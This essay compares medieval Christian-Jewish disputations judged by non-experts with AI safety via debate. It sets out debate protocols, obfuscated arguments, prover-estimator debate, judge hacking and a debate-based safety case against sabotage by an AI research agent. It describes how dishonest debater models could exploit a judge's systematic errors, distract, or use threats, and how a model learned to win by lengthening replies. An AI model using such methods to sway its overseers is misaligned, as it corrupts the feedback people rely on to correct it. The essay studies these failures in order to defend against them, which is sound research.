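# Judges who cannot check the arguments: the disputations of Paris, Barcelona and Tortosa and the judging of AI debate

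## Two kinds of debate before a judge who is not an expert

A disputation was a debate under set rules, and the universities of medieval Europe used it routinely in teaching. Kings and popes also held disputations, mostly between Christians and Jews. In three of these, at Paris in 1240, Barcelona in 1263 and Tortosa in 1413–14, the two sides argued about Hebrew and Aramaic books before rulers and churchmen, many of whom could not read the books.

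*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a less capable judge picks the winner, and developers reward the winning system in training.

In both settings the judge may be unqualified, meaning unable to settle the question, or to check the decisive evidence, without the debaters' help. When does the truth determine such a judge's verdict, and when does something else?

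### The university disputation

Bazán, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Literary Forms of Medieval Philosophy*, calls the disputed question "a regular form of teaching, apprenticeship and research". A master ran it and had to bring it to a solution. *The Medieval Culture of Disputation* (Novikoff, 2013) describes the ordinary version at Paris. The master announced the question beforehand. One student, the *opponens*, argued against the thesis, and another, the *respondens*, tried to answer those arguments and show where they were weak. The master then typically gave the determination (*determinatio*), his own answer to the question with replies to the arguments on the other side. He often gave it in a second session, sometimes much later, and in some cases he never gave one.

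The judge here was normally the most expert person in the room. He had picked the question and knew the authorities the students quoted, so he could still reach the right answer if both students argued badly. His standing was also at stake, since by Bazán's definition the determination confirmed him in his function as master.

Even so, contemporaries worried about showmanship, especially in the quodlibetal disputation (from *de quolibet*, "about anything at all"), which masters held in Advent and Lent. The audience chose the questions, and outsiders could attend. Haimeric de Vari, a chancellor of the University of Paris, compared disputing professors to fighting cocks. Novikoff retells a fourteenth-century sermon writer's story in which the theologian Albert the Great debated the devil, who was disguised as a student. The devil's three arguments were too deep for Albert to understand or answer,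 and he lost the first day's session. That night a voice gave him the missing step, and he won the next day. Although this is only a story, the sermon writer evidently found it natural that a learned man who was right could lose a day's debate.

### Disputations before a king or a pope

A disputation convened by a ruler kept the form of a debate but changed most of the circumstances around it. King Louis IX of France ordered the Paris disputation, and his mother, Queen Blanche, presided. King James I of Aragon hosted and judged the one at Barcelona. My Jewish Learning's *The Talmud on Trial* recounts that Benedict XIII, whom only part of a divided Church recognised as pope, convened the one at Tortosa.

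The Christian side set the questions. At Paris these were accusations against a Jewish book, and at Barcelona they were four Christian doctrines about the Messiah or the end of the Jewish ceremonial law. The Jewish speakers could defend themselves, but the Center for Online Judaic Studies notes that they could under no circumstances criticise the ruling faith. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Disputations and Polemics* describes some of these occasions as a "quasi-legal trial" of one side's convictions. The loser of a university debate lost face, but after the Paris disputation the authorities burned some twenty to twenty-four wagonloads of manuscripts. Other disputations ended more mildly, but the Christian side never faced a comparable penalty.

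The disputations grew partly out of the forced sermon, at which Jews had to listen to a Christian preacher. The earliest record of Jews being forced to attend is an edict of James I from 1242, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Disputation of Barcelona, 1263*. Listeners did not reply to a sermon, so the preachers could not tell what they thought of it. According to the Center for Online Judaic Studies, churchmen turned to disputations to force Jewish leaders to respond in public. This origin fits Barcelona and Tortosa better than Paris, where the disputation took place two years before the edict. The rabbis were there because the preachers wanted them to respond, whereas an AI debate has a second speaker to help the judge.

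Novikoff nevertheless sees the university's pattern in the Paris proceedings, where a formal inquiry and an official verdict followed the disputation, and the university's chancellor was among the clerics involved. The order of events is similar, but the judge's position was different, because a university master gave his determination on a subject he taught, in front of colleagues who could recognise a poor one.

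### What the medieval judge could not check

Much of the difficulty lay in the books. The Talmud is the central collection of rabbinic law and discussion, written in Hebrew and in Aramaic, a related language. Jews in France appealed to the pope, saying they could not practise their religion without it. The Talmud and other collections also contain aggadah, non-legal rabbinic writing that includes legends, moral sayings and free retellings of the Bible. Whether a Jew had to accept every such story as true was itself in dispute, so a debater could quote aggadah accurately and still leave open how much the quotation proved.

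A king or bishop who could not read Hebrew or Aramaic had to rely on someone else to tell him what these books contained, often a convert from Judaism. Nicholas Donin, the accuser at Paris, and Paul Christiani, the main Christian speaker at Barcelona, were both born Jewish. Another convert, Thibaut of Sézanne, helped compile the translations for the Latin dossier on the Paris case. The person best able to explain the texts to the judge was therefore often a party to the dispute.

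The clerics at Paris, who included Bishop William of Auvergne and the university's chancellor, Eudes of Châteauroux, knew Christian theology well. Once a passage was in Latin, they could judge expertly whether it clashed with Christian teaching. But unless they also read the original, they could not tell whether the translation was fair. The lay rulers had less expertise to draw on. In 1233, during the reign of James I, the Council of Tarragona had forbidden laypeople to dispute about the Catholic faith, in public or in private. Thirty years later the king, a layman, adjudicated a debate between two scholars over whether the Messiah had come.

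### Scalable oversight and the AI debate procedure

The modern problem is called scalable oversight. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines it as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. Here the term has the somewhat wider sense of supervising any AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda gives the ordinary example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether or how it will run.

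This matters because much AI training depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and training rewards the model for producing more of that kind. Irving and colleagues point out that tasks differ in how well this works. Some a person can simply demonstrate. Others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, are beyond most people to perform but easy to recognise when done well. Then there are answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice unaided. For these they proposed letting a second system point out the flaws, and letting the first reply. The procedure has five steps, and they illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation:

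1. Both systems, here called Alice and Bob, receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali.
3. They take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
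5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training pushes each system towards whatever makes it more likely to win.

A judge who stopped reading after the second step might choose Bali without having thought about passports, and one who stopped after Alice's objection might choose Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The exchange ends when one side sees nothing further that would change the judge's mind. The judge therefore sees only the line of argument that the two debaters chose to contest, not everything relevant to the choice. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They leave it to experiment to show where that holds.

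The last step turns the verdict into a numerical reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. One model plays both parts and is trained on both rewards. After training, the debate can be dropped, and users who ask a question get the answer from step two. A bad verdict therefore does more harm by strengthening a habit in the model than by getting one question wrong.

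Some researchers also use "debate" for a discussion among several models that ends in a majority vote. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from debate before a judge, which is the only kind discussed here.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers need a version with only one debater to find out whether the second adds anything. Michael and colleagues introduced such a version in 2023 and called it consultancy, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). A single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it, usually after asking questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares consultancy with debate. In the debate arm, one copy of OpenAI's model GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, over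 three rounds. In the consultancy arm, a single copy argued for the position the researchers had assigned it.

How well a judge does with a consultant depends on how the consultant's answer is chosen. Carro and colleagues ran their consultant once for each of the two possible answers, so it argued for the wrong one half the time, and a judge who always believed it would be right in 50 per cent of cases. Elasky and colleagues prefer "open consultancy", in which the system argues for the answer it reached itself, because the usual design makes consultancy look worse by ordering the system to argue for wrong answers. A judge who always trusts an open consultant is right exactly as often as the consultant. A reported advantage for debate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of consultancy it was compared with.

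A medieval judge who had only the accuser's translation of a passage, with nobody to contest it, was in the same position on that point as the judge of a consultancy.

### Which verdicts count as mistakes

Experimenters can score a judge because they choose questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with reference answers. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The medieval disputations have no such answer key, so historians cannot mark a verdict right or wrong on the truth of Judaism or Christianity, and this report does not require them to.

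This report applies a narrower test throughout, which concerns checkable claims, meaning claims within a dispute that someone can settle without deciding the main question. In the Christian account of the Paris disputation, as Novikoff reports it, Donin began by stating that the Talmud was four hundred years old. That would place it around the year 840, but historians usually date the completion of the Babylonian Talmud, the version at issue, to about the sixth century. Donin was wrong, and one can say so without deciding whether the book was blasphemous. The first proposition at Barcelona, that the Messiah had already come, was not checkable in this way. The two sides shared a scripture but disagreed about what would count as its fulfilment, so no manuscript or date could settle the question for them.

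A statement is "checkable" here if somebody with the languages and the books could check it, even if the judge could not. A judge who had neither could still ask for a second translator, or ask the other side whether the passage was really there. The test is limited, because a court that accepted only true statements could still reach a wrong verdict on a religion. But accepting a false statement shows that something in the procedure failed.

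### What a verdict may follow instead of the truth

One possibility is that the more skilled debater wins, whatever the merits of the case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that a set of rhetorical techniques, taken together, moved human verdicts towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. AI judges have similar weaknesses. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic gave longer and longer replies and won almost every time, until the researchers imposed a word limit.

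A judge may also defer to authority, whether that of a speaker, an office or whoever called the debate. The medieval disputations are the clearest examples, because one side's faith was also the ruler's and criticizing it was forbidden. AI supervision has a less obvious version of this problem. The UK AISI agenda leaves open whether people who get AI help in rating answers tend to ignore it or follow it "slavishly".

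A judge's prior belief can also affect the verdict. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before showing the debate, because a judge who gave the correct verdict afterwards might have known the answer all along. A Christian king already believed that the Messiah had come. If he ruled for the Christian side, one could not tell from the ruling alone whether argument, authority or his prior belief had produced it.

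Searches of the web and preprint archives turned up no earlier publication that compares AI debate with the medieval disputations, though one may exist. Church Life Journal's *From Essay to Disputation* connects disputation with AI, but as a teaching method, and Front Porch Republic's *Large Language Models and the New Scholasticism* (2025) likens language models to medieval schooling in a complaint about education. People who work on AI debate have drawn other parallels. Irving and colleagues used the board game Go, in which a novice can tell who won by counting the score. Eli Tyre's *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (2022) uses efficient markets, where competition drives prices down to the cost of production even if buyers are mistaken about what they will enjoy, so a market can work perfectly and still serve buyers badly. Tyre concluded that competition in debate likewise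 makes each side produce the most persuasive argument available, which need not be an argument for the truth if the judge is biased.

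## What the theory of AI debate requires of its judge

The theory of AI debate is an attempt to work out what kinds of judge and debate would make the truth the most persuasive thing to say. It starts from a mathematical result about ideal debaters and an ideal judge. Much of the later work deals with debaters or judges that are less than ideal.

### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues picture all the possible debates on a question as a tree. Each opening statement the first debater, Alice, could make is a branch, each reply her opponent, Bob, could make is a smaller branch, and so on to the tips, where a judge can see who is right. Fully justifying the correct answer would take the whole tree, because a claim holds only if it survives every objection. Nobody could read all of that, but two strong debaters who each choose their best moves trace a single path to a tip,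 and the result there is evidence of who would have won over the whole tree.

Their example is a debate over how many primes there are below one million. The answer is 78,498, which is far too many for a judge to count by hand. Alice lies and says 78,499. The rules require her to say how many of these are below 500,000 and how many are above. The true figures are 41,538 for the lower half and 36,960 for the upper half, so she must overstate at least one of them to make her halves add up to her total. Bob names a half that is wrong. Alice must split that half in the same way, Bob again names a false part, and after about twenty rounds they reach a single number that Alice calls prime and Bob does not. The judge tests that number and finds that it is not prime, so Alice loses, even though her total was wrong by only one. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to name. In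 the whole debate, the judge has only had to add, subtract and test one number.

In AI debate, one refuted point is enough to lose. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving any of their opponents' points unanswered. AI debate is short because the honest side may ignore everything except the other side's weakest point, but the judge then has the unusual task of ruling on that point alone. If Bob makes one moving argument and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge has to rule against Bob even if the moving one is still persuasive.

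### How far a weak judge can reach

Irving and colleagues measured the reach of such a judge with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, this program can answer the problems in a class that computer scientists call P. If somebody hands it a solution to check, it reaches the class NP. A large sudoku is an example, since filling in the grid is hard and checking a full grid is easy. A second party who may attack the solution extends the reach again, because Alice then needs a statement that survives every reply. For longer debates, the answer to a question *q* is yes if

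∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge H rules for her. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples are counting primes and playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

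Irving and colleagues proved that, for each problem in PSPACE, one can *choose* a judge for whom perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power gives the right answer. They treat this result as an analogy because they did not prove that every judge will do, or that a person will. They suppose that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' strength limits the result, and they leave open whether people are above it.

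Another difficulty is that people often decide by weighing several lines of evidence together, while a debate follows one line. Alice can summarize all the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of her summary. This works perfectly if the parts simply add up, as the primes do. Irving and colleagues were not sure whether it works when the parts combine in more complicated ways.

### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

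Real debaters do not play perfectly, so the method depends on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The main reason to believe this is that a lie has to be consistent with everything the other side can bring up. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both debaters see a photograph and the judge may see only one pixel. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, has to explain the green patch as something else, such as a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle. Bob has to keep each new invention consistent with his earlier ones, while Alice only has to describe what she sees.

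This reasoning requires the liar to commit to an answer. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The honest program won 89 per cent of the games when the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74 per cent when the lying program could change its digit during the game.

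Other lies are much easier to tell than to refute. A vague accusation can take one sentence to make and an afternoon to answer. So whether the premise is true must depend on the question and the rules.

### A model of when the truth wins

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model simple enough to prove when debate favours true answers. The model treats the world as a long list of features, and the question concerns some of them. Both debaters see the whole list. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time for N rounds, so the judge learns 2N features. The judge can check each revealed feature, so debaters gain nothing by lying about it. The judge also starts with a correct idea of how likely each possible world is, updates it correctly after each revelation, and favours the debater whose answer is closer to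 the resulting estimate. The judge's only error is to ignore the fact that debaters choose evidence to suit themselves.

If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the true answer wins, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. One more feature can remove this guarantee. Kovařík and Carey constructed questions with N + 1 relevant features on which the debate produces the worst possible error, and others that have a definite answer but on which the debaters' best strategy is to answer "fifty-fifty".

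Some of these questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a debate lasts ten rounds and the question is whether all eleven statements in a document are true. All of them are, but the honest side has time to establish only ten. The other side only has to talk about something else. A judge who thought each statement very unlikely at the start will still expect the eleventh to be false.

Other questions keep the judge unsettled to the end. If the question is whether the number of true statements is odd or even, the last unknown statement can always reverse the answer. A judge who expects each remaining statement to be false will go from nearly certain of one answer to nearly certain of the other each time a statement turns out to be true.

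Distraction most resembles the one-sentence accusation that takes an afternoon to answer. One debater reveals an unlikely problem, such as that a key witness was abroad that week, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely solution, that he came home for the day in question. The true answer has not changed, but the honest debater has lost a round. In harsher versions of the model, each objection takes several rounds to answer, and the judge runs out of patience before the honest debater can finish.

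Debate works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against the answer. Each piece then shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount, both sides present their strongest evidence, and the order of speaking does not matter. The remaining error depends only on how much evidence each side did not present.

Kovařík and Carey also derived a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the correct answer. If rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed changes the debaters' rewards much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still switching between the debaters over the last few statements, the debate has not settled the question.

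### The six conditions

Six conditions for trusting an unqualified judge's verdict follow from these results.

1. *The judge is competent on the final small question.* The PSPACE theorem needs this outright, since twenty rounds of halving are wasted on a judge who cannot test the last number. The judge need not understand every word. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long proof that comes down to whether one line of advanced algebra follows from three others that both sides accept. A person who does not know the terms may still see that it follows. But the evidence at the end must be something a debater cannot fake. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

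2. *The judge is impartial.* Kovařík and Carey's proofs assume a judge whose starting beliefs are accurate. In their model those beliefs stop mattering once the debaters have revealed everything relevant, and until then they fill in whatever is missing. A prejudice therefore does most harm in a short debate on a complicated question. Irving and colleagues worry about "belief bias", the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. All these results also assume that the judge has no stake in the outcome and gives the win to whichever side the final check favours.

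3. *Both sides are equally free to speak.* The PSPACE theorem covers every possible reply, and the result for N features needs each debater to be able to reveal every relevant one. A ban on a single decisive reply undoes both. Even a rule that binds both sides can hurt the honest one more. In the digit experiment, debaters could show only the bright pixels that made up the digit, so an honest player could not refute the answer "8" by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. Each side must also want to win. A speaker who expects punishment for winning is not playing the game that the proofs describe.

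4. *The two sides have equal ability and equal access to the evidence.* Irving and colleagues accept that if Alice is too strong, she may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. AI developers can avoid this by using the same model for both parts. Kovařík and Carey let both debaters see the whole world, and expect that where abilities differ the stronger debater will sometimes win from the weaker position.

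5. *The honest side can find the flaw.* The PSPACE theorem takes this for granted by giving the debaters unlimited computing power.

6. *Debaters cannot exploit the judge's errors.* The theorem takes this for granted too, because its judge is a program that never makes a mistake on the final question.

Most later theoretical work on AI debate concerns the last two conditions, which can fail even when the rules are fair and the judge is honest and careful.

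### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, so he knows that the argument contains a false step, but he cannot tell which one it is. He may challenge only one step, so he has to guess, and on average he picks the false one once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge examines a true step, finds that it is true, and gives the win to Alice. Training on these verdicts would reward the false answer 999 times for every penalty.

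This is an obfuscated argument. Alice does not have to know where the flaw is either. The judge cannot simply believe Bob whenever he says there is a flaw he cannot find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and the two debates would look alike.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a mathematical example that goes back to Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. She sorts the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a divisor. Both debaters know from the test that one of the ranges does, but Bob would have to find the divisor to say which, and that is so slow that the RSA encryption system relies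 on its difficulty. The debate about counting primes has the same weakness, since Bob can name the false half only if he knows the right counts.

One remedy is to stop narrowing the debate to a single step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, which gives up most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

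### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the zooming in, but Bob now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
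4. They repeat the procedure on that subclaim. If Bob's estimates for its parts do not match his earlier estimate for the whole, and Alice predicted the direction of the mismatch, she gains in proportion to its size.
5. At the lowest level, human judgement settles the remaining question, and the rules score Bob's last estimate against it.

In the debate with 1,000 steps, Bob can now say that each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. Alice has to show that he is wrong, but unless she knows which step is false, she will almost certainly pick a true one. Bob's estimate for that step is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so her reward will be tiny. Bob can still rate the whole argument as false, because his estimates may depend on one another, which lets him hold that at least one step is false while rating each one as probably true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always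 produce estimates that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth, and that he needs only moderately more computing than she does. His work grows roughly fourfold with each additional subclaim he has to rate at once, so in practice Alice would have to split a long argument into a few parts at a time.

A dishonest opponent can make an honest prover's true conclusion look unlikely. Suppose that Alice's 1,000 steps are all true and her conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob again gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If he treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The only errors Alice can point to in his ratings are that each is too low by a thousandth.

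The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. Formally, changing the probability of each subclaim by less than a small amount ε must change the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, where ρ is a fraction below one. The chain of 1,000 steps fails this requirement, since changing the probability of each step by 0.001 changes that of the conclusion by 0.63. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to the sensitivity analysis in a review of medical studies, in which researchers leave out one study at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to win with a true argument, although an honest Bob can still defeat a false one.

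An unstable argument can become stable if many independent pieces of evidence support each step and the majority decides. But the protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. Three Latin translations of a passage, all copied from one earlier translation, would count as three pieces of evidence but carry the information of one. If the debaters rely on such evidence, the judge may accept false conclusions. Somebody has to establish independence by other means, and this could be harder than the small question that debate was supposed to leave to the judge.

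The guarantee also holds only on average. If training reaches the right equilibrium and the other assumptions hold, Alice answers correctly on more than 1 − 4ε of the questions, which is 96 per cent when ε is 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not prove that the judge will identify the right side in each debate. An average may be enough for training a model on thousands of questions, but it gives much less assurance to somebody relying on a single verdict.

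### How little the judge has to read

While these results limit what debaters can do, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's minimum workload. It defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

The judge needs to read very few bits. Suppose the answer to a question depends on a computation with a million elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits because 20 yes-or-no choices can single out one item in a million. The judge then reads Alice's result for that step and its two input bits, and checks whether they fit. In total, the judge reads 23 bits from a record of more than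 a million. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. More generally, the researchers show that the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem in PSPACE, and for a slightly larger class that allows the judge some fixed advice for each length of question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol can achieve slower than logarithmic growth.

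This saves human time, but the judge in the proof is a machine that reads its 23 bits without error. The verdict on a million steps rests on a single step, so a judge who misreads that step can reverse the verdict, and nothing in the rest of the record will correct the mistake.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which replaces the two debaters with one AI system that answers a person's questions, allows for people who make mistakes while checking. Each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true one another chance to fail. If a person wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound answers, and a claim must pass twenty checks in a row, about 18 per cent of true claims will fail even when the AI system answers every question properly.

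### Judge hacking

How often a judge makes mistakes matters less than whether a debater can find them. A judge who is wrong about 1 per cent of short claims is 99 per cent accurate on claims picked at random, but a dishonest debater looks for the claims that the judge gets wrong. If 10,000 different claims could serve in the argument, about 100 of them will fool the judge, and the debater needs to find only one.

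The debate about primes shows how one such claim can decide a large question. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, which is an easy mistake to make (it is 7 times 13), and is right about every other number below a million. Alice says that there are 78,499 primes in that range, which is one too many. Each time she has to split her count, she puts the extra prime in the part that contains 91. Bob correctly names the false part every time, and after nineteen or twenty challenges the debate comes down to whether 91 is prime. The judge rules that it is, and Alice wins.

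If the rules gave Bob one more turn, he could point out that 7 times 13 is 91, and a judge who can multiply would see the mistake. So the errors that matter are those that remain after the best available correction. If an honest opponent could talk the judge out of 90 of the 100 mistaken beliefs in the earlier example, ten would remain, and a dishonest debater needs only one. Beliefs that the judge holds out of loyalty or pride are more likely than arithmetic mistakes to be among the ten.

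Mistakes from tiredness or inattention can happen on any claim, and the judge will probably get the same claim right if asked again, so a debater cannot plan around them. In training, they make the reward noisier without steadily favouring one side. Systematic mistakes recur every time, and because training strengthens any kind of argument that keeps winning, a debater can learn to exploit them without knowing they exist. Because good average performance can hide systematic failures, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calls for a worst-case bound on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the AI system uses.

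In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, the classifier's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits when it saw randomly chosen pixels. When a dishonest debater chose some of the pixels, it could look for weaknesses the classifier already had, and its successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. If three judges were each wrong about 1 per cent of claims, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about roughly three claims in 10,000. Three judges with the same upbringing and training might make mostly the same 100 mistakes in those 10,000 claims. Kovařík and Carey also mention ways to influence a judge without arguing about the question. A bribe or a threat works as long as the judge believes it, whether or not the debater could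 carry it out.

### What a safety case assumes about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They argue that debate training could keep the share of wrong answers below a known limit, and that continued training during use could hold it there. They then assume the worst about the remaining errors and ask whether so few could do serious damage.

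One of Buhl and colleagues' main assumptions is "good human input". People cannot judge every training debate, so a model that imitates human judges decides most of them. The assumption therefore has to limit both how far the human judges systematically depart from the truth and how far the model systematically departs from the judges. It does not cover random errors, which Buhl and colleagues expect to average out over training. They propose to test people in subjects such as mathematics, where known answers exist to check their verdicts against, but a judge who is reliable there may not be reliable elsewhere. They also do not know how small the systematic error has to be. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case, even though they leave out questions that involve value judgements and think that emotional and moral bias matters less in AI research than in other subjects.

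They also describe a weakness that comes from showing the judge only the tips of the tree. A debater could use a word in one sense in one branch and in another sense elsewhere, so that each small claim is acceptable but the whole argument is invalid. A judge who sees one branch at a time may never notice. Some protocols penalize such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

Buhl and colleagues want a more thorough check for the finished research paper, which the company would accept only if it passed every one of several separate debates. This would catch errors the judge makes by chance, but a paper that exploited a systematic error could pass every time. In 2025 they did not think a strong safety case of this kind was possible with existing techniques.

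Their suggested improvements include better tools for judges, a better choice of judges, and a rule that lets debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. This rule would make honest use of what the debaters may well know about the judge's weaknesses. But a dishonest debater could also use it to block a damaging question that the judge would have answered correctly, so somebody would still have to decide which objections to allow.

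## How a layperson can choose between two experts

A well-designed AI debate ends on a question small enough for the judge to answer. Most people who must choose between disagreeing experts never get such a question. A juror may hear two medical professors disagree about whether an industrial chemical causes lung cancer, and at the end of the trial still face a question that takes a toxicologist to answer. Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to work out what a person in this position can reasonably base a choice on.

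### Five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice who faces two supposed experts with opposite answers. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five things that might justify him in trusting one expert more than the other: the arguments they give, whether further experts agree with them, how other experts appraise them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

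**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if the novice cannot check it and "exoteric" if he can. A novice has *direct* justification for a conclusion when he has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support it. An AI debate that ends on whether 91 is prime is meant to give the judge this kind of justification. In most expert disputes too many of the premises are esoteric, so the novice has to rely on *indirect* justification. He infers from the way one expert argues that she knows more, and from her greater knowledge that she is probably right. For example, he may see that she replies to all of her opponent's evidence and that her opponent never answers hers, even though he cannot tell whether her replies are good.

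Goldman regards being better at rebutting an opponent's arguments as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. He puts less weight on quick and smooth answers, because coaching can produce them. The rules of a debate can also make rebuttals a less reliable sign. In AI debate, the honest side may ignore everything except its opponent's weakest point, so the points it leaves unanswered are weak evidence against it. In other debates, the rules may forbid a speaker to give his best answer, and he will then seem to have no answer.

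**Agreement.** Whether a second expert's agreement adds anything depends on how she came to agree. Suppose the first expert believes a claim of this kind 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. Her belief multiplies the odds in its favour by four, so a novice who began at even odds should move to 80 per cent. A second expert who is just as reliable, and who reached the same view independently, multiplies the odds by four again and takes him to 94 per cent. Now replace the second expert with a follower who repeats nine in ten of the first expert's opinions, true or false. The novice should stay at 80 per cent, since the follower was equally likely to agree either way. In general, the agreement of a second person, Y, with a first, X, is further evidence for a claim H only if

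P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

When experts are divided, a small group who worked independently can outweigh a larger group who follow a leader. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless. A follower may, for example, have had good reasons for choosing his leader over several rivals. That choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable, even if the follower has since repeated everything the leader said.

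Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who use the methods and accept the basic facts that the examiners consider correct. If the examiners share a mistake, a degree is partly evidence that its holder makes the same mistake.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Thirty-eight per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to fund research on drugs that already look promising, so bias need not explain the whole gap. A novice can often find out who paid an expert, but this does not help if both experts have something to gain. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect.

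Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to see whether there is one. If somebody's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that she knows something he does not. He can then also give some credit to people she trained or vouches for.

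Jurors, however, cannot investigate the witnesses' past performance, and the answers to some questions never become checkable by a layperson. Later events seldom show everyone who was right in a dispute about scripture. A judge could still start a small track record for each side during the dispute by asking a third party to check some of its quotations.

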